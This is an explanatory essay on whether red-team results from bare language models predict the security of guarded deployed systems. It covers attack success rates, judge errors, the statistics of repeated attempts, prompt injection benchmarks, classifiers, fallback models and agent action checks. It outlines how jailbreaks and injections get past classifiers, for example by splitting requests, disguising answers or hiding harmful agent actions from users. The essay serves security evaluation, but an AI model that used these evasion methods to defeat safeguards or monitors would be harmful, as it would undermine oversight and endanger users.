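# Whether red-team results on a bare AI model predict the security of the deployed system with guardrails

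## The bare model, the deployed system and what it means to predict

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" side plays the enemy, and computer security used it long before artificial intelligence did. In AI, the target is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code or operate other software. The red team may consist of employees, contractors, bounty hunters or another AI model. It sends requests that the target should refuse, and a judge or an automatic check counts how many attempts succeed. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

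Testers often run these attacks on the model alone, before release, without the filters, product instructions and permission checks that the deployed system will have. People then treat a low attack success rate as good news about the product and a high one as a warning. Whether either inference holds depends on exactly what was tested and on what "predict" means.

### Attacks and protections

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to help with something its safeguards should stop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behaviour. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal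 if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Anthropic's description has no such threshold, so two testers who both report "no universal jailbreak" may have ruled out slightly different things.

Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, because the attacker need not be the user. Suppose an AI assistant reads its owner's email, and a stranger sends a message with instructions for the assistant hidden in the text. If the assistant follows them, the stranger controls what it does and the owner is the victim. The attack needs a channel through which outside content reaches the model. A test of only typed questions and answers has no such channel, so it provides little evidence about this danger.

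Guardrails are the protections that a developer or deployer adds around a trained model. One example is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. Another is a classifier, a separate model or probe that flags risky inputs, outputs or actions. Other guardrails check permissions before the model may use a tool, or send a flagged request to a different and usually less capable model, which is called fallback. FAR.AI uses the broader term "safeguard" for both guardrails and refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Refusal training is part of the model in every product that uses it, while a guardrail protects only the products that include it.

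### Three test subjects under one name

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, make it unusually easy to isolate the effect of guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Any difference in security between the two must therefore come from the guardrails. Fable 5.1 went on general release, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic explained at the launch of the June predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that they had the same relationship, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos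 5.2* (2026) describes it for the November successors too.

Behind the name of a model like this one stand at least three things that people test.

The helpful-only variant is a version of the model that is trained to comply with nearly all requests and is not sold to the public. Testers use it to measure what the model could do if it never refused, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model was able to help. Anthropic ran the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 through a simulated online influence campaign, and it scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. A high score on this kind of test is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get the same help.

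The bare model has had safety training but has no guardrails around it. In the card's tests of harmful requests, it is the core model, accessed through the API (the interface programmers use) with no system prompt. It usually refuses these requests, but there is no other safeguard to stop an attacker who gets past the refusal.

The deployed system is what users and attackers interact with. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens the model's internal activity for signs of cyber-related work and passes suspicious traffic to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Someone using the claude.ai website also gets a system prompt written by Anthropic, while a programmer using the API may write a different one or none. "The deployed system" therefore refers to several configurations, which change over time.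 In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. An attacker who tried Fable 5 in July therefore faced different safeguards than in its first days.

The model names can mislead. The card's summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", its section on methods says the model "has no safeguards", and its cyber tests ran with safeguards off. These statements are probably consistent, with vetted customers receiving some protections that Anthropic removed for testing, but a hurried reader could take Mythos 5.1 for either a bare model or a lightly guarded product. The chapter on harmful requests uses the names Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 largely interchangeably, and the main results table gives bare-model figures in the row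 for Fable 5.1. The card states the configuration, but someone who copied only the name and the percentage would attribute the bare model's result to the guarded product.

### Four claims inside one verb

A tester who says that a result for the bare model predicts the security of the deployed system could mean any of four things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The strongest claim is that if 5% of attempts succeed against the model, about 5% will succeed against the product. Anthropic's card allows a simple check of this, though only for plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. Anthropic sent its models harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, first through the API without a system prompt and then on claude.ai with one. The company reports the share of harmless responses. The table subtracts that share from 100% to show how often each model gave help that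 the graders counted as harmful.

| Model | Bare model | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate on claude.ai was about an eleventh of the bare model's. Anthropic left out its real-time probes in both conditions, so even the lower rate describes a partly guarded system. Dividing every bare result by a fixed number would not reliably predict the deployed rate, because moving to claude.ai divided Opus 5's rate by only two and a half.

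The order of the four models in the table changes when the system prompt is added. Fable 5.1 has the worst bare result, but with the system prompt it is practically level with Fable 5 at the top, while Opus 5 drops to last place. This matters to a buyer choosing between models, who may not need exact rates but does need to know which model will be safer with guardrails. A buyer who went by the bare results would have avoided one of the two best performers. However, the percentages are small, and a different set of requests might have produced a different order.

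Tests on the bare model might also be used to predict which attacks will work on the deployed system, rather than how often they will succeed. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, without application-level protections. Against the larger standard model, single-message attacks succeeded 7.24% of the time and attacks spread over several exchanges succeeded 61.22% of the time. Cisco advises deployers to monitor whole conversations and to give priority to detecting the attack procedures that did best in its tests. That advice makes sense if the attacks that beat the bare model also threaten the finished product, but they may not. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the bare test came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic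 reports that the claude.ai system prompt substantially reduced this behaviour.

The last claim treats the bare result as an upper limit on risk, on the assumption that guardrails can only help. Anthropic's cyber tests follow a similar logic. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. The company reports no such result for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests and left Fable performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The bare figure serves as an upper limit on what the guarded version could do if every guardrail failed. Treating the bare model's attack success rate as an upper limit is a stronger assumption, and it can be wrong. In a simulated control room described below, one model did slightly worse with guardrails switched on. Any such limit also covers only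 the attacks that the testers tried. A more skilful attacker might beat both the bare model and the product more often than the test suggested.

### Where the main positions stand

Security firms that test models in isolation tend to defend the results as a baseline. Cisco, for example, says that its tests left out output filtering, rate limits and other production controls, and it expects attack success rates to be significantly lower in properly protected applications. It uses the results as guidance on which model to choose and where to add protection. The reasoning is that a deployer needs to know how well the model resists attacks unaided before deciding what safeguards to add.

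The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take a more radical position in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that the model is the wrong place to look for safety, because most safety questions can't be answered until someone specifies the context of use. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message can look like any other email, and the harmful part is on a web page or in a file that the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Since no jailbreak is needed, a model with a perfect score on a jailbreak test could still be used for phishing.

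Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their argument, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also say the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection than to misuse. They would keep red teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since they think any model can be misused. The defences they prefer, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, lie outside the AI product and its guardrails. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts some of this but objects to the blanket rule. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding where to put each one takes judgement.

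*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) distinguishes between the model, the product and the wider system. It recommends that red teams start from realistic threats and from what a particular product must not do, rather than from abstract categories of harm, and that they include system-level monitoring in their work.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of attacks on teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Lee and colleagues conclude that guardrails cannot be certified apart from the model they wrap. A guardrail acts on what the model produces, so its usefulness depends on how that model phrases its actions, cites procedures and responds to claims of authority. If they are right, a deployer cannot reliably estimate the security of the deployed system by subtracting a guardrail's advertised effect from the bare model's score, because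 the guardrail may have been tested with a different model.

FAR.AI attacks models with the safeguards that developers ship. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies through the companies' own APIs, because firms that host their models can add defences beyond safety training and usually do. They measured the combined resistance of model and guardrails in direct chat, without tools, which is closer to what a paying attacker would meet than any laboratory copy of the model. In an earlier FAR.AI project, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) recommend attacks designed specifically to get past several layers, because an attack that fails against a layered system may simply have been built for an unprotected one.

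## What a red-team test of a bare model measures

Every prediction about the deployed system starts from an attack success rate, which depends on the tester's decisions as well as on the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one small test in several ways to see how much the result would change. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests from a public list, and had three judges score the answers. Two of the models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but anyone who tests a model has to make the same decisions.

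### Choosing goals and attacks

A test begins with a list of requests the model should refuse. If the list includes harmless requests, the attack success rate counts helpful answers as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, whose 160 prompts were supposed to breach the usage policies of large AI providers. One of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Without any jailbreak, the models "failed" on 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts, and on 80% or more in some categories. Many of these failures were probably answers to harmless questions.

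The tester then needs attacks, which can come from a static set or an automated attacker. A static set is easy to replay. An automated attacker writes new attacks and improves with practice, so it matters which model it practised on. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, trained its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from outside the Claude family, therefore urges caution in comparing Shade's results across models. An attacker trained on one family may miss the weaknesses of another, which would make the unfamiliar model look more secure than it is.

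The format of the attack can change which model looks best. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single-message attacks to each of 15 closed models and also attacked them over several exchanges. Single-message attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.19%, but attacks over several exchanges succeeded against it 11.16% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate for these longer attacks, 7.89%. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, however, longer attacks succeeded almost 35 percentage points less often than single messages did.

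### Setting the number of attempts and running the target

Someone who allows one attempt per goal and someone who allows a hundred are measuring different things. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single test may still comply if asked repeatedly. They sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. On a single try, none of the three judges had counted any of its answers as a success. After 100 tries, the judge that looked most closely at the content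 counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check found at least one for about 42%.

The number of responses allowed can also affect which attack appears stronger. In the original set-up against another model, Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewriting the request was allowed up to 25 responses per goal, while one that wraps the request in a fictional story was allowed one. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Even when attacks get the same number of attempts, some use far more computation for each one.

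Even a bare model has settings that may affect its red-team results. Conley and Chang found that switching on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, was associated with a 44.83-point drop in the success of multi-exchange attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Testers can get such a setting wrong without noticing. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when thinking was in fact on, because the default had changed.

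### What the judge's mistakes do to the rate

After the target answers, a person or a program has to decide whether the attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The simplest checks the answer for common refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model that follows written instructions to score how specific and convincing the answer is.

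Attacks that translated the request into a less widely spoken language had a success rate of 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on which of these judges scored the answers. Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped the attacker.

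Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the average effect of such mistakes. Let a be the share of attempts that truly succeed. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It raises more false alarms on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other. The measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, so the systems appear to differ in security even though only the judge's errors differ.

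False alarms matter most when few attacks succeed, because nearly all outputs are then harmless and even a small share of them can outnumber the real successes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate will be 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes will be false. False alarms also distort comparisons between a bare model and a guarded one. If guardrails cut the true rate from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 10.8% to 2.9%, so a tenfold improvement appears to be less than fourfold. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both systems. It may make fewer mistakes on the guarded one, because a standard block notice is easier to recognise than a rambling answer.

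Real judges can be at least this unreliable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports success rates of 4.4%, 0.3% and 0.12% for the same outputs, depending on how it used two judges to label them. On the 20 hardest prompts, one judge labelled about 1.4% of the outputs as successes, and almost all of those labels were wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success on about three quarters of such prompts, even against a model that never failed.

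*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds that the judges often did little better than chance. The comparison was unusually hard for them because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Still, an attack success rate counts flagged outputs. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

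### When two rates can be compared

The last step is to calculate a success rate, and testers use different denominators. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, with the probes that look for prompt injection switched off. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports both figures. Quoting only one could make the same system look fairly secure or badly exposed, depending on which was chosen.

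Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). In their analogy, a medical trial compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The new treatment could look better for no medical reason, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help. To avoid the equivalent mistake, a red-team tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the test should represent and what resources the attacker has. In the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, the definition of the attack success rate was often ambiguous.

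One of their examples of an invalid comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack and 31% for a well-known rival. The new attack varied the settings that control how a model picks its words. It produced 392 responses per prompt, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The rival attack got only one response per prompt. With 392 independent tries, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

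Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They sent the 160 plain prompts from Chu and colleagues' evaluation to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original evaluation had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two evaluations used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

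These objections apply to rates, but not to using red teaming to find weaknesses. One verified jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever denominator the tester uses to calculate the rate.

Tests of a bare model and its guarded version should differ only in the guardrails. If a developer replays a fixed list of attacks against the bare model and then invites skilled outsiders to attack the product for a month, the difference in attack success rates reflects the attackers as well as the guardrails. Useful guardrails could even look harmful if the outsiders succeed more often than the fixed list did.

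### Repeated attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark

The formula for k attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside content rather than from the user, provides a way to check these assumptions.

The benchmark grew out of public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. A program checked for the action, which leaves less room for error than grading how harmful an answer is, and a language model checked the final message for concealment. Participants could see the model's response before deciding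 whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The paper reports the success rate as a share of attempts, which is 3.2%, though it would be 12.8% as a share of submissions.

Models fail much more often on a benchmark built from a competition's successful attacks than they did in the competition itself. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them against every model. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% in the competition to 45% in the replay for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates rose because the replayed set excluded every attack that had failed in the competition. Even so, many attacks failed when replayed against the same model they had originally beaten.

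The results also depend on which models the attacks had already worked on. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A test that mostly uses attacks that had worked on weak models will therefore make a robust model look more secure than it is.

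The version in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they transferred well between models. This selection probably makes the score higher than new attacks would achieve, since an attack that has beaten several models has a better chance against the next. But it tends to exclude attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one model, and those are just as useful to someone who wants to break into only one product. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because targets usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. Anthropic has also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks since earlier cards, so a change from an older score may come from the new material. The Claude models had no protections specific to prompt injection, but they weren't fully bare, because standard classifiers could send a request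 to an older model.

The table compares Anthropic's results with what the formula gives when p is the one-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

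Fable 5's measured success rate is lower than the formula predicts at 10 attempts, and the gap is wider at 15. Rounding can't explain this, because even 0.55%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.6%, would give 5.4% and 7.9%. Rounding may explain the results for Fable 5.1. Anthropic counts five successes in 7,124 runs of that model, or 0.07%. At that rate the formula gives 0.7% and 1.0%, which match the measured rates, though five successes are too few to test the formula properly.

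The most likely reason for Fable 5's shortfall is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of repeated attempts at mathematical problems and jailbreaks, finds that the formula fits each problem or prompt separately but not the average over many of unequal difficulty. Suppose that 4.8% of attacks succeed in one scenario out of eight and none succeed in the other seven. The average success rate is then 0.6% for a single attempt. It rises to 4.9% after 10 attempts and 6.5% after 15, exactly the rates measured for Fable 5. Extra attempts achieve nothing in the seven secure scenarios, and in the eighth many of them come after an earlier attack has already succeeded. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but unequal difficulty alone could produce these numbers.

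Other results in the card also suggest that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where it operated a graphical interface, but in only 0.3% of coding cases and in none where it used other tools. In the Shade coding test, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts per scenario should have broken about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only seven.

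Attempts are also correlated because attackers reuse ideas. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model that resists one of these will probably resist many of the others, so trying all 63 tests it much less thoroughly than trying 63 different ideas. But attackers also learn, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Successes against several models came faster after roughly 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had discovered a method they could reuse.

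A one-attempt success rate doesn't determine how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by changing how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. Across most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Similarly, two guardrails could reduce the one-attempt rate equally but differ greatly in how well they protect against 15 attempts, if one blocked a few scenarios completely and the other made every scenario slightly harder.

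### Cisco's test of the gpt-oss-safeguard models

Cisco tested four open-weight OpenAI models in 2026, including the larger gpt-oss model whose results appeared earlier. The four were the standard gpt-oss model and a variant called gpt-oss-safeguard, each in the same two sizes. Cisco's testers sent attacks and read the responses without looking inside the models. Some attacks were a single message, while in others the attacker refined the request over several exchanges.

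| Model | Single message | Several exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco states that all four models ran without application-level protections. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the models in the second and fourth rows as trained to label content according to a policy that the user supplies. They are not guarded versions of the models in the first and third rows, though the name "safeguard" may suggest it. In a product they would typically work as classifiers alongside a chat model, but Cisco attacked them as if they were the chat model.

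Cisco acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't intend gpt-oss-safeguard for chat and that OpenAI recommends its standard models for that use. It defends the test by arguing that anyone can download the weights and deploy them as they like. The figures are a useful warning for anyone who does use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but they provide no evidence about how many attacks the model would catch as a classifier.

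The safeguard variant had a worse overall rate than the standard model of the same size in all four comparisons, though Cisco describes the variants' security improvements as inconsistent. Cisco doesn't report the number of tests or how it judged the results. The four multi-exchange percentages each correspond to a whole number out of 98, which suggests 98 conversations per model. If so, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b differ by one conversation, while the two larger models differ by 17, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

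Cisco attributes the higher multi-exchange rates to the attacker's ability to build up context, but some of the increase may come from having more chances. If single-message attempts against gpt-oss-120b were independent, about 13 of them would raise the chance of at least one success from 7.24% to more than 61%. To separate the two effects, Cisco would have to give the single-message attacker as many tries as the conversational one.

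The company also has a commercial interest in high rates, since the same post recommends its own security product, AI Defense, as a remedy. However, the company states the main limitation near the beginning of the post and again at the end. To measure the protection that gpt-oss-safeguard offers, testers would instead need to attack a chat model with and without gpt-oss-safeguard checking its inputs and outputs.

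## How guardrails act on a request

A classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard is only one of the guardrails that a deployed system may apply to a request. Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to ask Fable 5.1 to find out why a login page crashes and fix it. The request is legitimate but close enough to security work to set off a classifier. The model will also have to read outside web pages and run commands. Different guardrails can block the task, change what the model reads, send the request to another model, or ask a person to decide.

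### From the system prompt to the answer

The system prompt comes first. Its instructions may make the model's answer more cautious, but it doesn't inspect the request, and the user still gets an ordinary answer. A system prompt can't stop a model that fails to follow it, and it can make the model refuse too often. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests on sensitive subjects without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them with the claude.ai system prompt. That increase is small compared with the drop in harmful answers reported earlier.

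While the model processes the request, a probe can read its activations, the numbers that the network computes at each step. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In training, they averaged the scores over several consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) so that one odd token wouldn't get a whole conversation flagged. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

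As in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, a probe that uses little compute can pass anything suspicious to a slower classifier, usually a language model trained for the purpose. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it only escalates requests. In one version by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage was a small language model that sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

The attacks a classifier misses depend partly on what text it reads. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and two kinds of attack got past them. One split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the other made the model disguise its answer so that the harm was hard to recognise without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it,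 along with the preceding conversation. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is less than half the rate, but two is a very small number, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

Classifiers also miss whatever their developer leaves out of scope. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 cover malware and exploit development, but not scams that involve no malware. Other classifiers cover some of the remaining topics.

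The model also decides whether to answer a request. It can use the whole conversation to decide and can refuse requests that no classifier covers, but it can't check who the user is or what they intend. Its judgement can also get worse as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier.

A programmer using the API can tell which of these layers refused a request. Anthropic's developer documentation lists three kinds of refusal. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, a classifier's refusal carries a special marker, and a request that fails a basic input check returns an error code. A red-team tester who records all three as "refused" can't tell whether the model or a guardrail stopped the attack.

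A classifier may also interrupt an answer after the user has received part of it. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker can keep it.

### Fallback in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in all these areas.

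Requests about developing advanced language models had a separate safeguard, which users at first couldn't see. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. Anthropic decided that hiding the safeguard was the wrong choice and switched to a visible fallback. Notices help attackers by showing them which requests to reword, but without notices, an outside tester may not know which safeguard shaped an answer.

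Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, gives the current arrangement for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Type of flagged request | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Development of advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The system blocks the request, with no fallback |

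The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. The programmer with the broken login page could therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. The programmer would see a notice explaining the switch and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to another model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

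On the API, fallback is off until the developer sets it up, so a request that gets an Opus answer in the Claude app may get only a refusal on the API. Once an API conversation falls back, Anthropic usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a long red-team conversation is flagged early, the attacker may therefore be attacking Opus for most of the test.

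Fallback is uncommon in ordinary use. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between users. The help page warns people who do routine security work to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Red-team tests trigger fallback far more often than ordinary work. In the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, Anthropic counted fallbacks in 60% of Fable 5's runs and 23% of Fable 5.1's.

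### What an agent reads and what it does

So far the programmer's request has produced only text. To repair the login page, the model has to work as an agent, using tools to read files, visit websites and run commands. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with automatic checks. It guards the agent's work at two points, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

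The first check is a prompt injection probe, which scans web pages, files and command output before the model reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. The model still reads the content. The check fails if the probe misses the attack or the model ignores the warning.

The second check covers the agent's actions. Fixed rules immediately allow some of them, including reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project. Most others, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the user authorised the action. If the agent came across a stray password while repairing the login page and tried to use it, the classifier should block the attempt. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.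 After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and no argument can change their result, but they ignore context. A rule that allows every Python script allows almost anything a computer can do, whatever the script is for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

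A language model can weigh context, but someone may be able to talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic therefore shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, and the content the agent has read, which might contain an injection. As a result, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

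An injection must get past both checks to do damage through an action that the classifier reviews. It must either evade the probe or influence the agent despite the warning, and then lead the agent to an action that looks like something the user wanted.

The older alternative to auto mode is to ask a person to approve each action, which works poorly when requests are frequent. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did coding work during which they were asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode allowed six commands that the testers refused, and both allowed another 110.

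The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. The comparison is also with people who click "approve" out of habit. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Looking across conversations

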